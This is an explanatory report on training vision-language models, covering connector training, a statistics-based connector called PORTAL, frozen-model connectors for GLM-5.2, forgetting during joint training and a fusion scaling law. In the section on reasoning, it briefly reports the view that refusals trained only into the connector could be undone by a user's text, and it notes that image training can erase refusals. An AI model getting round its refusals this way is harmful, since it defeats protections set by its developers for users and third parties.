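A toy model with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices shows the mechanism. The image feature is 2 and the connector weight is 0.1, so the visual token is 0.2. The frozen language model multiplies this by 3 to get a score of 0.6 for the correct word, against 0 for the only alternative. The correct word therefore has a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.44. The loss changes by −0.35 per unit of score, the score by 3 per unit of visual token, and the visual token by 2 per unit of connector weight. Multiplying these gives a gradient of −2.1 for the connector weight. The language model's weight of 3 affects this gradient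 but is not updated. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connector weight rises to 0.31, which raises the correct word's probability to 0.87.

Freezing the language model cuts its training computation by only about a third, because the error must still pass back through it to reach the connector. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight, passing the error back to the inputs takes two more, and working out updates for the weights takes another two. Freezing removes only the last two. It saves more memory, because common optimisers store two extra numbers for every weight they train. The encoder comes before the connector, so the error never has to pass back through the encoder.

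*LoopVL* gives a recent example of the scale of this stage. Its connector is a two-layer MLP with about 3.9 million parameters, trained from random weights on roughly 559,000 image-caption pairs. Each image uses 256 to 1,024 visual tokens, and the stage uses 0.33 billion tokens in total. At 256 pairs per step, one pass through the data takes about 2,200 steps. The peak learning rate is $10^{-3}$, fifty times the rate for the language model's weights in the next stage, which uses 49 billion tokens. Before training, the team rescaled the image features to the typical size of the language model's word embeddings. They also replaced the input images to check whether the model's responses changed.

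### Whether developers can skip the stage

Later stages usually keep training the connector, and *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair et al., 2024) found that it did not need a stage of its own. The paper followed the LLaVA-1.5 design, with a CLIP encoder and the language model Vicuna, and compared the usual two stages with instruction tuning alone, starting from a randomly initialized connector. Skipping the first stage improved overall performance on 12 benchmarks (p = 0.0056) and reduced training compute by 20% to 25%.

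In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. They built models around 23 different encoders, again with Vicuna, and first trained the connector alone on 0, 500,000 or 1.2 million examples. They then trained all the models on the same 737,000 instruction examples. More connector data improved scores on general and vision-centred benchmarks for every type of encoder. It also improved scores on documents and charts when the encoder had learned from image-text pairs. Results on knowledge questions were mixed.

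An appendix to *MAIRA-1* (2023), a paper on a model that writes radiology reports, gives evidence for skipping separate connector training. Starting from a trained connector lowered a clinical accuracy score from 20.2 to 18.4. However, the team had trained that connector on the same report-writing task as the full model, so the test provides little information about training on general captions. By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues found that models that skipped the caption stage scored an average of four points lower on classification.

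### How many pairs the connector needs

Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, tried to explain the disagreement by studying what the connector learns. They trained connectors on 11 different fractions of LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 captioned images, then trained every model on the same 665,000 instruction examples. To make this many training runs practical, they used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They averaged scores over 16 benchmarks and also looked at individual ones, including TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

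| Share of the 558,000 pairs | Average of 16 benchmarks | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.9 | 17.0 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 32.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| 40% | 38.3 | 35.2 |
| 100% | 38.2 | 35.7 |

The first 56,000 pairs produced 85% of the gain in the average score, and the first 112,000 produced 93%. The score stopped improving after 40% of the data. A larger set of 1.2 million longer captions did no better, peaking at 38.1 with 40% of its data.

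About a quarter of the total gain comes from one benchmark, MMBench, on which the model without a connector stage scored only 10.1. Reading also improved for longer than the average score did. With the 1.2 million longer captions, the TextVQA score rose from 30.7 at 20% of the data to 34.4 at 100%, while the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. A developer building a model to read documents therefore has some reason to train the connector for longer.

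Gröger and colleagues conclude that the stage does "coarse alignment". On this view, the connector only has to move image features into a region that the language model can use, and instruction tuning completes the alignment.

### Averaging two connectors

If many connectors would do equally well, it might be possible to blend two of them. Gröger and colleagues trained two connectors from the same random starting weights, one on the 558,000 short captions and one on the 1.2 million longer ones. They then mixed the weights:

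$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{short}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{long}}.$$

After instruction tuning, the mixtures at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75 all had a better average score than either original connector, and the equal mixture was best.

Averaging two connectors trained on the same captions from different random starts did not work. Each connector scored about 80 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a model's captions match reference captions, but their average scored 0.7.

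This failure is common when averaging separately initialised networks, and a small example shows one reason. Suppose a connector takes two numbers and has two hidden units. In connector A, the first unit carries the first number and the second unit carries the second. In connector B, the units have swapped roles, and the output layer swaps the numbers back. Given (4, 0), both connectors return (4, 0). After averaging their weights, each hidden unit receives half of each number, and the output is (2, 2). The averaged connector also returns (2, 2) for (0, 4), so the distinction between the two inputs is lost.

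The two random starts led to equally good connectors with very different weights, which supports the idea that many different connectors work. The results are weaker evidence about how precise a good connector has to be, because connectors with the same starting weights may have stayed close enough to average well. Gröger and colleagues also used different measures for the two comparisons, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

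### Building a connector without training

Gröger and colleagues built a connector called PORTAL directly from statistics, without captions or gradient steps. It gives the visual tokens the same average and spread as the language model's word embeddings.

Suppose image features and word embeddings are single numbers. The image features have a mean of 1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2, while the word embeddings have a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. A connector of the form $z = wx + b$ produces outputs with mean $w + b$ and spread $2|w|$. Matching the spread requires $2|w| = 0.5$, so $w = 0.25$, and matching the mean then requires $b = -0.25$. In general,

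$$w = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}, \qquad b = \mu_t - w\mu_s,$$

where $s$ stands for the image features and $t$ for the text. An image feature of 3, which is one spread above the image mean, becomes 0.5, which is one spread above the text mean.

A weight of −0.25 with an offset of 0.25 would also match the mean and spread. In optimal transport, the theory behind PORTAL, the best map is the one that moves the values least. The positive weight moves them by an average squared distance of 3.25, compared with 7.25 for the negative one.

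Real features have thousands of dimensions that vary together, so PORTAL first finds the directions along which each kind of vector varies most. It keeps the top 512 directions for images, in a matrix $V_s$, and the top 512 for text, in $V_t$. The spread along each direction goes into $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$. Then

$$W_1 = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^{\top}, \qquad b_1 = \mu_t - W_1\mu_s.$$

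Applied from right to left, the factors of $W_1$ express an image feature along the image directions, rescale each value as in the one-dimensional example, and place the results along the text directions. These two quantities become the first layer of the usual two-layer MLP. The second layer starts as the identity, which passes its input through unchanged. The calculation needs about 1,000 images without captions and takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

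PORTAL pairs the directions by rank alone. It maps the direction in which images vary most to the direction in which word embeddings vary most, whether or not the two are related in meaning. Even the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so the software can produce either version of the one-dimensional map. Nothing in this method places a picture of an apple near the word "apple", so the language model has to learn what the visual tokens mean during instruction tuning.

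Gröger and colleagues suggest why such a crude match might be enough. Language models rescale token vectors before computing attention, so the vectors' directions matter more than their lengths. For vectors with zero mean and equal length, the covariance determines how widely the directions spread. This spread can be measured by $\omega$, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two random vectors. If the variance is spread evenly over $d$ directions, then $\omega = 1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.1 for 100 directions. Raw CLIP features had an $\omega$ of 0.23. PORTAL lowered this to 0.10 for Vicuna, whose word embeddings had an $\omega$ of 0.056.

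But trained connectors do not make this change. LLaVA-1.5's own connector had an $\omega$ of 0.23, the same as the raw features, and the average of its outputs was very far from the average word embedding. It still gave slightly better results than PORTAL with the same models. Matching the statistics of text is therefore one way to get a usable connector, but ordinary connector training does not do this. Gröger and colleagues do not claim that this matching is the only mechanism.

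### PORTAL, trained connectors and random connectors

They compared PORTAL with a connector trained on all 558,000 pairs and with a random one. Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which updated the connector and the language model, so "random" means only that the connector wasn't first trained on its own. The last column gives PORTAL's score on four tests of reading text, documents and charts, as a percentage of the score for the connector trained on all the pairs.

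| Encoder and language model | Trained | Random | PORTAL | PORTAL, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vicuna 7B | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 96.6% |
| SigLIP, Vicuna 7B | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 97.6% |
| CLIP, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 103.9% |
| CLIP, Llama 3.2 1B | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 112.1% |
| CLIP, Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 92.6% |
| CLIP, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 106.1% overall, 121.1% reading |
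| CLIP, OLMo 2 1B | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 92.9% |

PORTAL beat the trained connector with both Llama models and the smallest Qwen. In those cases, the random connector had done about as well as the trained one, so ordinary connector training had contributed almost nothing. The other four pairs are a harder test because training the connector did help them. PORTAL recovered 96% of that benefit with SigLIP, about 80% with the Vicuna and CLIP pair and with the larger Qwen, and about half with OLMo.

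The results with random connectors partly explain the older dispute. Skipping the stage lowered the score by 17% with SigLIP and not at all with the smallest Qwen, so tests on different pairs can easily give different results. But Karamcheti and colleagues found that skipping the stage improved results with CLIP and Vicuna, the pair that lost 3.1 points here. On the two benchmarks that are in both studies' averages and have clear results here, the random connector was 3.0 points behind on questions about diagrams and 4.5 behind on TextVQA. Differences in training software or settings may be responsible, but nobody has tested this. Gröger and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their error margins cover the choice of test questions but not random variation between training runs.

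PORTAL was worse at reading text than the trained connector in all four pairs where training had helped. With the larger Qwen, the trained connector scored 23.0 on questions about scanned documents, compared with 18.9 for PORTAL and 17.6 for the random connector. Training on captions seems to teach the connector something about the layout of letters that it cannot get from means and spreads. PORTAL's average over all seven pairs was 102.4% of the trained score, but the small models on which ordinary training had failed pull that average up.

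More instruction tuning may make up for this. With 3.2 million instruction examples, PORTAL scored 0.8 points higher than the trained connector overall and 1.2 points higher on reading. That comparison didn't include a randomly initialized connector, so the starting point may no longer matter with this much tuning. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, PORTAL matched or beat the trained connector in all seven pairs.

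PORTAL looks most useful as a starting point for a short connector stage. With CLIP and Vicuna, training from PORTAL on about 4,000 captions matched the result of training on the full 558,000 pairs, with 1/135 of the computation. Training on 10,000 captions gave a better result than the full set. A developer who plans to train the language model afterwards can probably use a tenth to a fifth of the usual data, or a few thousand captions when starting from PORTAL. Anyone using a new encoder or building a document reader should first compare the shorter stage with a full run.

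### A connector for a 743-billion-parameter model

All of these experiments train the language model after the connector, so later training can compensate for a poor connector. If the language model stays frozen throughout, the connector has to do all the adapting. Lee and colleagues took this approach with GLM-5.2, which cannot process images on its own.

For *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, Baseten used the encoder from Kimi K2.6, another company's vision-language model, and trained a two-layer MLP of about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% of the language model's size. According to the model card, the MLP merges two-by-two blocks of patches, each a vector of 1,152 numbers, and outputs vectors of 6,144 numbers. One image can take up as many as 4,096 visual tokens.

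The training data was 131,072 conversations about images, generated by the model Kimi K3. The loss had the same form as the captioning loss, with an answer in place of the caption. For the smaller Qwen3 models trained for comparison, the run made two passes over the data in 2,048 steps.

#### Starting from another model's connector

Kimi K2.6 already had a connector, but its outputs suited Kimi's embedding space. Lee and colleagues used the vocabulary to translate between the two spaces. The language models shared 95,369 tokens, and for each one the team had an embedding $e^{\text{src}}$ in Kimi and an embedding $e^{\text{tgt}}$ in the target model. They fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $c$ to make $We^{\text{src}} + c$ as close as possible to $e^{\text{tgt}}$ over all the shared tokens. The last layer of Kimi's connector computes $W_2h + b_2$, so they could build the translation into it:

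$$W(W_2h + b_2) + c = (WW_2)\,h + (Wb_2 + c).$$

The connector keeps its size, and the fit takes minutes. Unlike PORTAL, this method uses matching words, so it may preserve meaning. But the fit was poor, so the translation is only a rough start. For the Qwen3 models, the relative squared error was 0.77 to 0.89, where predicting zero for every embedding would give 1. The team reports no run from random weights, so it is unclear how much the translated connector helped.

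#### A long plateau in the loss

With Qwen3, the training loss fell quickly to about 0.95, drifted down to 0.80 over hundreds of steps, and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came at step 647 for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose loss ended near 0.16, and around step 1,100 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A developer might have stopped at step 600, thinking that training had finished.

The connector was already passing on image information during the plateau. On 16 examples, removing the image raised the loss from about 0.9 to 4.01. Lee and colleagues think the connector had not yet learned to put this information in a form the frozen model could easily use. They also tried letting visual tokens attend to one another in both directions and placing them at the start of the prompt. These choices moved the drop in loss to anywhere between steps 647 and 1,230 but barely changed the final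 benchmark scores. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, showed no comparable plateau, though their training set-ups differed.

### What the frozen model gained from images

MMMU-Pro contains 1,730 multiple-choice questions from 30 academic subjects, many with charts or diagrams. BLINK has 14 visual tasks, six with one image and eight with several. The blind score is the same system's score without the image.

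| Benchmark | Chance | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

On MMMU-Pro, GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them, a gain of 14.5 points. With a connector for the newer GLM-5.3, the gain was 21.0 points, for a score of 62.9%. These are large gains for a module of this size, but most of GLM-5.2's score still comes from general knowledge and from clues in the questions and answer options.

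Scores without a blind comparison are therefore hard to interpret. A separate project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, connected the unchanged GLM-5.2 to a Gemma 4 encoder and scored 52.0% on MMMU with images, below the 63.6% that Lee and colleagues measured without images. The two tests used different settings and slightly different sets of questions, so the comparison does not prove that the Gemma connector is useless. Measuring how much the model gains from images would require repeating the project's test without them.

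The benefit of images also varied by task. With images, GLM-5.2 gained 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on judging which of two things is closer, but it gained only 4.1 on locating objects and lost 14.1 on judging which surface is lighter. In the MMMU questions, images raised the accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7%, since the figures were often in the picture, while the art score fell from 63.3% to 56.7%.

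The frozen parts can also supply abilities that the connector's training data never covered. Baseten, which ran the study, wrote that GLM could name people who were not mentioned in that data. The encoder must have preserved enough detail to distinguish each face, and the language model had already learned the names. Removing private names from the connector's captions would therefore not prevent the combined model from identifying people.

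#### Several images at once

GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points on tasks with several images. In 44.5% of its responses to these tasks, the scoring program could not find an answer and picked one at random, compared with 1.7% without the images. The training data contained only single images, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge from such data.

That conclusion is too strong for both models. Nemotron also trained on single images, yet it gained 8.8 points on the same tasks. It did so even though 30% of its responses had no readable answer. GLM-5.2's random picks may also hide some ability.

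Further training suggests that the connector's size was not the main obstacle. In each run, the team trained GLM-5.2's connector on another 1,000 examples of one task. For testing, they combined each question's images into a single picture and had the model score the answer options instead of writing a response. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two pictures, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging which pictures are alike. Counting improved by only 5.8 points. Combined accuracy on the other 13 tasks hardly fell in any run and usually rose. A connector with 50 million parameters can evidently learn some skill at comparing images from suitable data, though a model that receives the images separately may still struggle.

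#### Losing and recovering the ability to reason

Training on answers with empty reasoning sections had suppressed the frozen models' written reasoning, most strongly in the smaller Qwen3 models. The table gives scores on MMMU-Pro with reasoning switched on, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Qwen3 size | Responses with reasoning, before | Score, before | Score, after |
|---|---|---|---|
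| 4 billion | 19% | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| 8 billion | 26% | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| 14 billion | 81% | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| 32 billion | 62% | 44.4 | 43.4 |

For the reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues turned mathematics problems into images, so that the model could solve them only by reading the image. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. Half of the reward was for a correct result, a quarter for writing any reasoning, and a quarter for the right format. Training again updated only the connector. It is unsurprising that the models resumed reasoning, since they were directly rewarded for it, but the two smaller models also gained more than five points on MMMU-Pro. The larger models, which had kept more of their reasoning, gained little or nothing.

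Lee and colleagues compare the connector's influence on a frozen model to that of instructions in a prompt, which a stronger prompt can override. So if a developer taught the model to refuse requests only by training the connector, a user's text might be enough to undo those refusals.

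## Training the language model on images and text together

A frozen language model processes visual tokens with layers trained only on text. Joint training lets those layers adapt to tasks an MLP connector cannot do, such as comparing objects or following a line across a chart. It also improved classification in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. Most developers therefore unfreeze the language model after the connector stage, even though this may weaken its existing abilities.

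### How a model forgets

The captioning loss measures only how well the model predicts captions. If changing a weight improves captions slightly but ruins the model's arithmetic or its refusals, training will still make the change, because the captions contain no arithmetic problems or requests it should refuse that would raise the loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, a text loss of $(w-1)^2$ and a caption loss of $(w-3)^2$. Text training has brought $w$ to 1. Training on captions alone then moves it towards 3, where the text loss is 4. If half of the training data is text, $w$ settles at 2 and the text loss is 1. With 10% captions, $w$ settles at 1.2 and the text loss is 0.04. In this example, the text loss after mixed training is proportional to the square of the share of captions.

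Liew and colleagues found that keeping 22% text in the final phase of training prevented a severe loss of language ability in a model of about 300 million parameters. They trained one model for 32,000 steps on text and then for 25,000 steps on captions alone. A second model received nearly the same data in a different order, with 24,000 steps of text followed by 32,000 steps on a mix of 78% captions and 22% text. The text loss ended at 6.31 in the first model and 3.53 in the second. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, perplexity was 2,466 for the first model and 80 for the second.

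### Text data, loss weights and learning rates

Mixing ordinary text into joint training is the most direct way to protect the model's ability to predict text, because any damage to that ability then raises the loss. The amount of protection depends on how the developer weights the ordinary text against the image-text data.

*GroundAnything*, a model for locating things in images, averages the loss over text tokens and over image-text tokens separately and then adds the two averages:

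$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{text}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{text}} \ell_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{img}}}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image-text}} \ell_j .$$

Suppose a batch has 9,000 text tokens and 1,000 answer tokens from questions about images. A single average of the loss over all 10,000 would give text 90% of the weight. Averaging the loss separately for each kind of data and weighting the two averages equally gives each half, so an answer token counts nine times as much as a text token. This keeps the balance steady from batch to batch. It increases the influence of text when there are fewer text tokens than answer tokens, and reduces it when there are more. Text tokens often outnumber answer tokens because every token of a text document counts towards the loss, while an image-text example contributes only its answer.

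Shapourian and colleagues used 100 billion tokens in the joint training of Zyphra's model, but only 4 billion of them were answer tokens that counted towards the loss. They added up the loss over several small batches and divided it by the total number of answer tokens, which gave long answers more weight than short ones. Including the questions in the loss worked less well.

A low learning rate also limits forgetting. In the one-weight example, ten steps of gradient descent on captions alone at a rate of 0.1 move $w$ to 2.79 and raise the text loss to 3.19. At a rate of 0.01, $w$ reaches only 1.37 and the text loss is 0.13. But the caption loss is then 2.67, compared with 0.05 at the higher rate, so much of the reduction in forgetting comes from learning less from the captions. *GroundAnything* uses a peak rate of $10^{-5}$ for the language model in joint training and gradually lowers it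 to a tenth of that. Liew and colleagues found that lowering the rate at the end of training also reversed a substantial part of the forgetting in runs with little text.

Developers can also add capacity that only images use. Shapourian and colleagues argue that images and text have very different statistics, so when both share the same weights, improving one can degrade the other. They gave the language model LoRA modules that are active only at visual tokens. The modules start at zero, and a penalty on their size keeps the image pathway from drifting too far from the text pathway. Unlike CogVLM, which freezes the language model's original weights, the Zyphra model trains them too, so its behaviour on plain text can still change. Shapourian and colleagues believe the design preserves more of the model's language ability, but they evaluated the finished model on image tasks, which cannot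 confirm this.

### Three recipes from 2026

Kimi K2.5 was a leading open-weight model when Moonshot released it in early 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes joint training on a far larger scale than for the other two models here. The model's successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and also accepts images.

| | GroundAnything | ZAYA1-VL-8B | Kimi K2.5 |
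|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | ZAYA1-8B | Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion parameters |
| First visual stage | Connector alone | Connector alone | Encoder, 1 trillion tokens |
| Joint training | Over 700 billion tokens, including the connector stage | 100 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens, then 700 billion with longer inputs |
| Plain text | In the main joint stage | In instruction tuning | Throughout joint training |
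| Other protection | Separate loss averages, low learning rate | LoRA modules for visual tokens | Constant, moderate share of images |

*GroundAnything* first trains the connector, then every module on plain text and general image-text data. The third stage trains on visual questions, instructions, captions and video, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. This stage has no set quota of plain text, so it does less to protect the model's language ability. The model specialises in writing coordinates only after these three stages. The 30 benchmarks for the finished model all test locating things in images, so they provide little evidence of how much language ability it kept.

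Shapourian and colleagues used about a seventh as many tokens. They raised the maximum image size from 0.8 to 6.3 megapixels over the first 35% of joint training, so the early steps took less compute. They kept Muon for the language model and AdamW for the encoder, the optimisers each had used in earlier training. Because their language model routes each token to a few of its many expert sub-networks, each expert processes only part of a batch. They made the batches large enough for every expert to receive at least 30,000 answer tokens per update.

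Joint training of Kimi K2.5 used 15 trillion tokens, as many as Kimi K2's text training. The mixture included captions, interleaved documents, video and screenshots along with ordinary text. Joint training started from Kimi K2's base model, before any chat training, so the model had few learned refusals that it could erase.

Moonshot then did its supervised tuning on text alone. The team wanted the model to use tools on images, for example by writing code that crops a picture or counts pixels, and good text examples of tool use were easier to find. In early tests, adding image examples gave much worse results on such tasks, perhaps because the examples were poor. After text-only tuning, the model still had some faults, including that it tended to ignore the image, and the team addressed these with reinforcement learning on visual tasks. During that stage, scores on three text benchmarks rose,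 from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2. Reinforcement learning on images evidently doesn't have to harm performance on text, but without a comparison run on text problems, it is hard to tell whether the images caused the gain or whether any further reinforcement learning would have.

### Different meanings of "early" and "late"

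Some papers use "early fusion" and "late fusion" to describe when training on images begins, but others define the terms differently. Whether Kimi K2.5 counts as early or late fusion depends on the definition.

*Kimi K2.5* describes its approach as early fusion because the share of images stays constant throughout joint training, but that training began after 15 trillion tokens of text. Liew and colleagues cite it as an example of early fusion, although it would be late fusion under their formal definition, which requires early fusion to start at the first step. An and colleagues classify models by architecture and put Kimi K2.5 under mid-fusion because it has a separate encoder. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) uses "early fusion" to mean inserting image vectors at an early layer of the network, regardless of the training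 schedule. "Native" is also used loosely and can mean either training from scratch on images and text or a long period of joint training.

### Moonshot's test of timing

Moonshot tested three schedules that differed in when they introduced images. Each run used the same total amounts of text and image data, with images making up 10% of all tokens, so runs that introduced images later had a higher proportion of them in the remaining steps.

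| Start of image training | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| After 50% of training | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

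The run that introduced images earliest scored higher than the run that introduced them latest on all six measures, by 4.8 points on visual reasoning and by less than a point on text reasoning and code. This is good evidence for introducing images early when a developer is pretraining a model anyway. It doesn't show that training on images improves performance on text, since all three runs included images. The released model first received images about halfway through its training if Kimi K2's pretraining is counted, so its schedule was closer to the one in the second row.

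### A scaling law for fusion

Liew and colleagues tried to predict such results with a formula. They trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, using a SigLIP 2 encoder, educational web text, and rewritten captions from LAION's cleaned release. All weights were trainable once they added images to the training data. They fitted most of the formula on a model of about 300 million parameters.

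The formula predicts the loss on held-out text or captions from three quantities. $D_{\text{pt}}$ is the amount of text-only training, $D_{\text{cpt}}$ is the amount of training after images come in, and $R$ is the share of caption data in that second period. The formula measures data in steps of about a million tokens. It has the form

$$L = L_0 + A\,D_{\text{base}}^{-\alpha} \pm B_0\,\rho(R)\,\Phi(D_{\text{cpt}}),$$

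with a plus sign for text and a minus sign for captions.

#### Base learning and exchange rates

$L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $A\,D_{\text{base}}^{-\alpha}$ is the part that shrinks as data grows. For text, $\alpha$ is 0.622, so doubling the data reduces that part by about 35%.

$D_{\text{base}}$ counts all the training data, but a token of another kind counts for more or less than one. Liew and colleagues call the factor an exchange rate, $w$. For the two losses,

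$$D_{\text{base,cap}} = w_{\text{cap}}D_{\text{pt}} + \big(R + w_{\text{cap}}(1-R)\big)D_{\text{cpt}},$$

$$D_{\text{base,txt}} = D_{\text{pt}} + \big(w_{\text{txt}}R + (1-R)\big)D_{\text{cpt}}.$$

The fitted $w_{\text{cap}}$ is 0.013, so 100 billion tokens of earlier text count as only 1.3 billion caption tokens for the caption loss. For the text loss, a caption token counts as 0.44 of a text token. A token from a web document with images counts as 0.77 of a text token, which is consistent with these documents' closer resemblance to ordinary text.

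Text pretraining can still be useful to a vision-language model even though the exchange rate is tiny. Predicting a short caption takes little knowledge, while answering a question about a chart also takes language skills that the model learns from text.

#### The shift from mixing

When captions enter the training data, the text loss jumps above the curve that the base term predicts and then stays above it. The caption loss drops below its curve in the same way. $B_0$ sets the largest possible size of this shift, and $\rho$ gives the fraction of it that a particular mixture causes:

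$$\rho(R) = \frac{kR}{kR + (1-R)}.$$

Liew and colleagues justify this form by analogy with a reversible chemical reaction. In this analogy, the model's capacity consists of sites that each serve either text or images. Caption data converts text sites to image sites at a rate proportional to $kR$, and text data converts them back at a rate proportional to $1-R$. The two flows balance when a fraction $\rho(R)$ of the sites serve images. Liew and colleagues call the analogy a toy model, and it explains the shape of the formula without proving that networks work this way.

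For the text loss, $k$ is 0.105 and $B_0$ is 0.741. When captions make up half of the data, $\rho = 0.0525/0.5525 = 0.095$, and the lasting penalty is $0.741 \times 0.095 \approx 0.07$ nats. When they make up 80%, $\rho$ is 0.296 and the penalty is about 0.22 nats. These penalties raise perplexity by about 7% and 25%. As in the one-weight example, the penalty grows faster than the caption share. With web documents instead of captions, the fitted values give penalties of only about 0.03 and 0.08 nats.

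The last factor, $\Phi$, describes how quickly the shift builds up:

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+u)^{\beta}}, \qquad u = \frac{D_{\text{cpt}}\,(1 - R + kR)}{\tau}.$$

$\Phi$ starts at 0 and approaches 1. For text, $\tau$ is 32.8 steps and $\beta$ is 0.463, so at a caption share of 50% the penalty reaches 74% of its final size after 1,000 steps and 91% after 10,000. Most of the damage to text scores from that mixture therefore appears early in joint training.

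#### A full example

If the 300-million-parameter model trains on text for 32,000 steps and then on equal parts text and captions for 24,000 more, the effective amount of text is $32{,}000 + (0.438 \times 0.5 + 0.5) \times 24{,}000 = 49{,}256$ steps.

| | After text training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, $L_0$ | 3.243 | 3.243 |
| Base learning | 0.133 | 0.102 |
| Shift | 0 | 0.066 |
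| Text loss | 3.376 | 3.411 |

The model keeps learning from text during joint training, which offsets about half of the penalty, but its text loss still ends slightly higher than it began. If all 24,000 steps had been text, the text loss would have fallen to 3.337. For the caption loss, the effective amount of data is 12,572 steps. The 32,000 steps of earlier text contribute only 416 of these.

A developer who already has a text-trained model can also use the law to choose a mixture. Training on 20 billion caption tokens takes 25 billion tokens in total at a caption share of 80% and 40 billion at 50%. The extra 15 billion text tokens cut the lasting text penalty from 0.22 to 0.07.

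### Early and late fusion on a fixed budget

Now suppose the total amounts of text and captions, $T_{\text{txt}}$ and $T_{\text{cap}}$, are fixed, and only the starting point for images can move. Adding up the terms gives

$$D_{\text{base,cap}} = w_{\text{cap}}T_{\text{txt}} + T_{\text{cap}},$$

which no longer depends on $D_{\text{pt}}$. The same happens for text. A token has the same exchange rate whenever it appears, so timing affects only the shift. Starting later squeezes the captions into fewer steps, raises $R$ and enlarges the shift. That lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. On this formula, the best schedule for text starts with images immediately, and the best for captions puts all of the text first.

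Liew and colleagues tested this with about 56,000 steps of training. Their models had no instruction tuning and could not reliably answer questions, so the team turned each question from MME and GQA into statements and checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the true one. For questions about scanned documents (DocVQA), they measured perplexity on the correct answer, where lower is better. The results for the model of about a billion parameters were:

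| Text-only steps first | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag (text) | MME | GQA | DocVQA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% | 3.10 |
| 16,000 | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0% | 71.2% | 41.6% | 2.94 |
| 24,000 | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% | 41.6% | 2.67 |
| 32,000 | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% | 42.1% | 2.80 |

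Both losses changed as the law predicts. Late fusion's advantage on captions shrank with model size. The gap in caption loss between the first and last schedules was 0.159 for the 300-million-parameter model and 0.095 for the larger one. To match late fusion on captions, early fusion would have needed about 39 billion more caption tokens at the smaller size and 23 billion more at the larger. The text penalty hardly changed with size. Liew and colleagues conclude that early fusion better preserves text performance, late fusion achieves lower vision loss, and early fusion becomes relatively more favourable as models grow.

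They recommend early fusion overall because late fusion's lower caption loss brought no consistent gain on visual benchmarks. The text scores in the last row make late fusion look worse than it usually is, since developers rarely train on captions with no text at all. That run is also outside the range of the text formula, which they fitted only for caption shares up to 82%. The 24,000-step schedule is a fairer example of late fusion. It scored 2.9 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and about the same on MME and GQA. It did better on documents, with a perplexity of 2.67 against 3.10. The smaller model showed the same pattern on HellaSwag and documents, with smaller differences. The evidence for early fusion is therefore strong on text and less settled on vision, though Moonshot's results also favour an early start.

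Comparing the two schedules under a fixed budget also assumes that the developer must pay for text pretraining either way. A team that downloads a text-trained model doesn't have to. Most teams will only be able to afford late fusion, and they will need to decide how much text to mix in with the images.

### How far the law can be stretched

The formula accurately predicted runs that Liew and colleagues had kept out of the fit, including runs with later starting points or longer joint training. Its typical error on these runs was 0.004 for text and 0.008 for captions. After roughly the first 10,000 steps, it also predicted early-fusion runs well.

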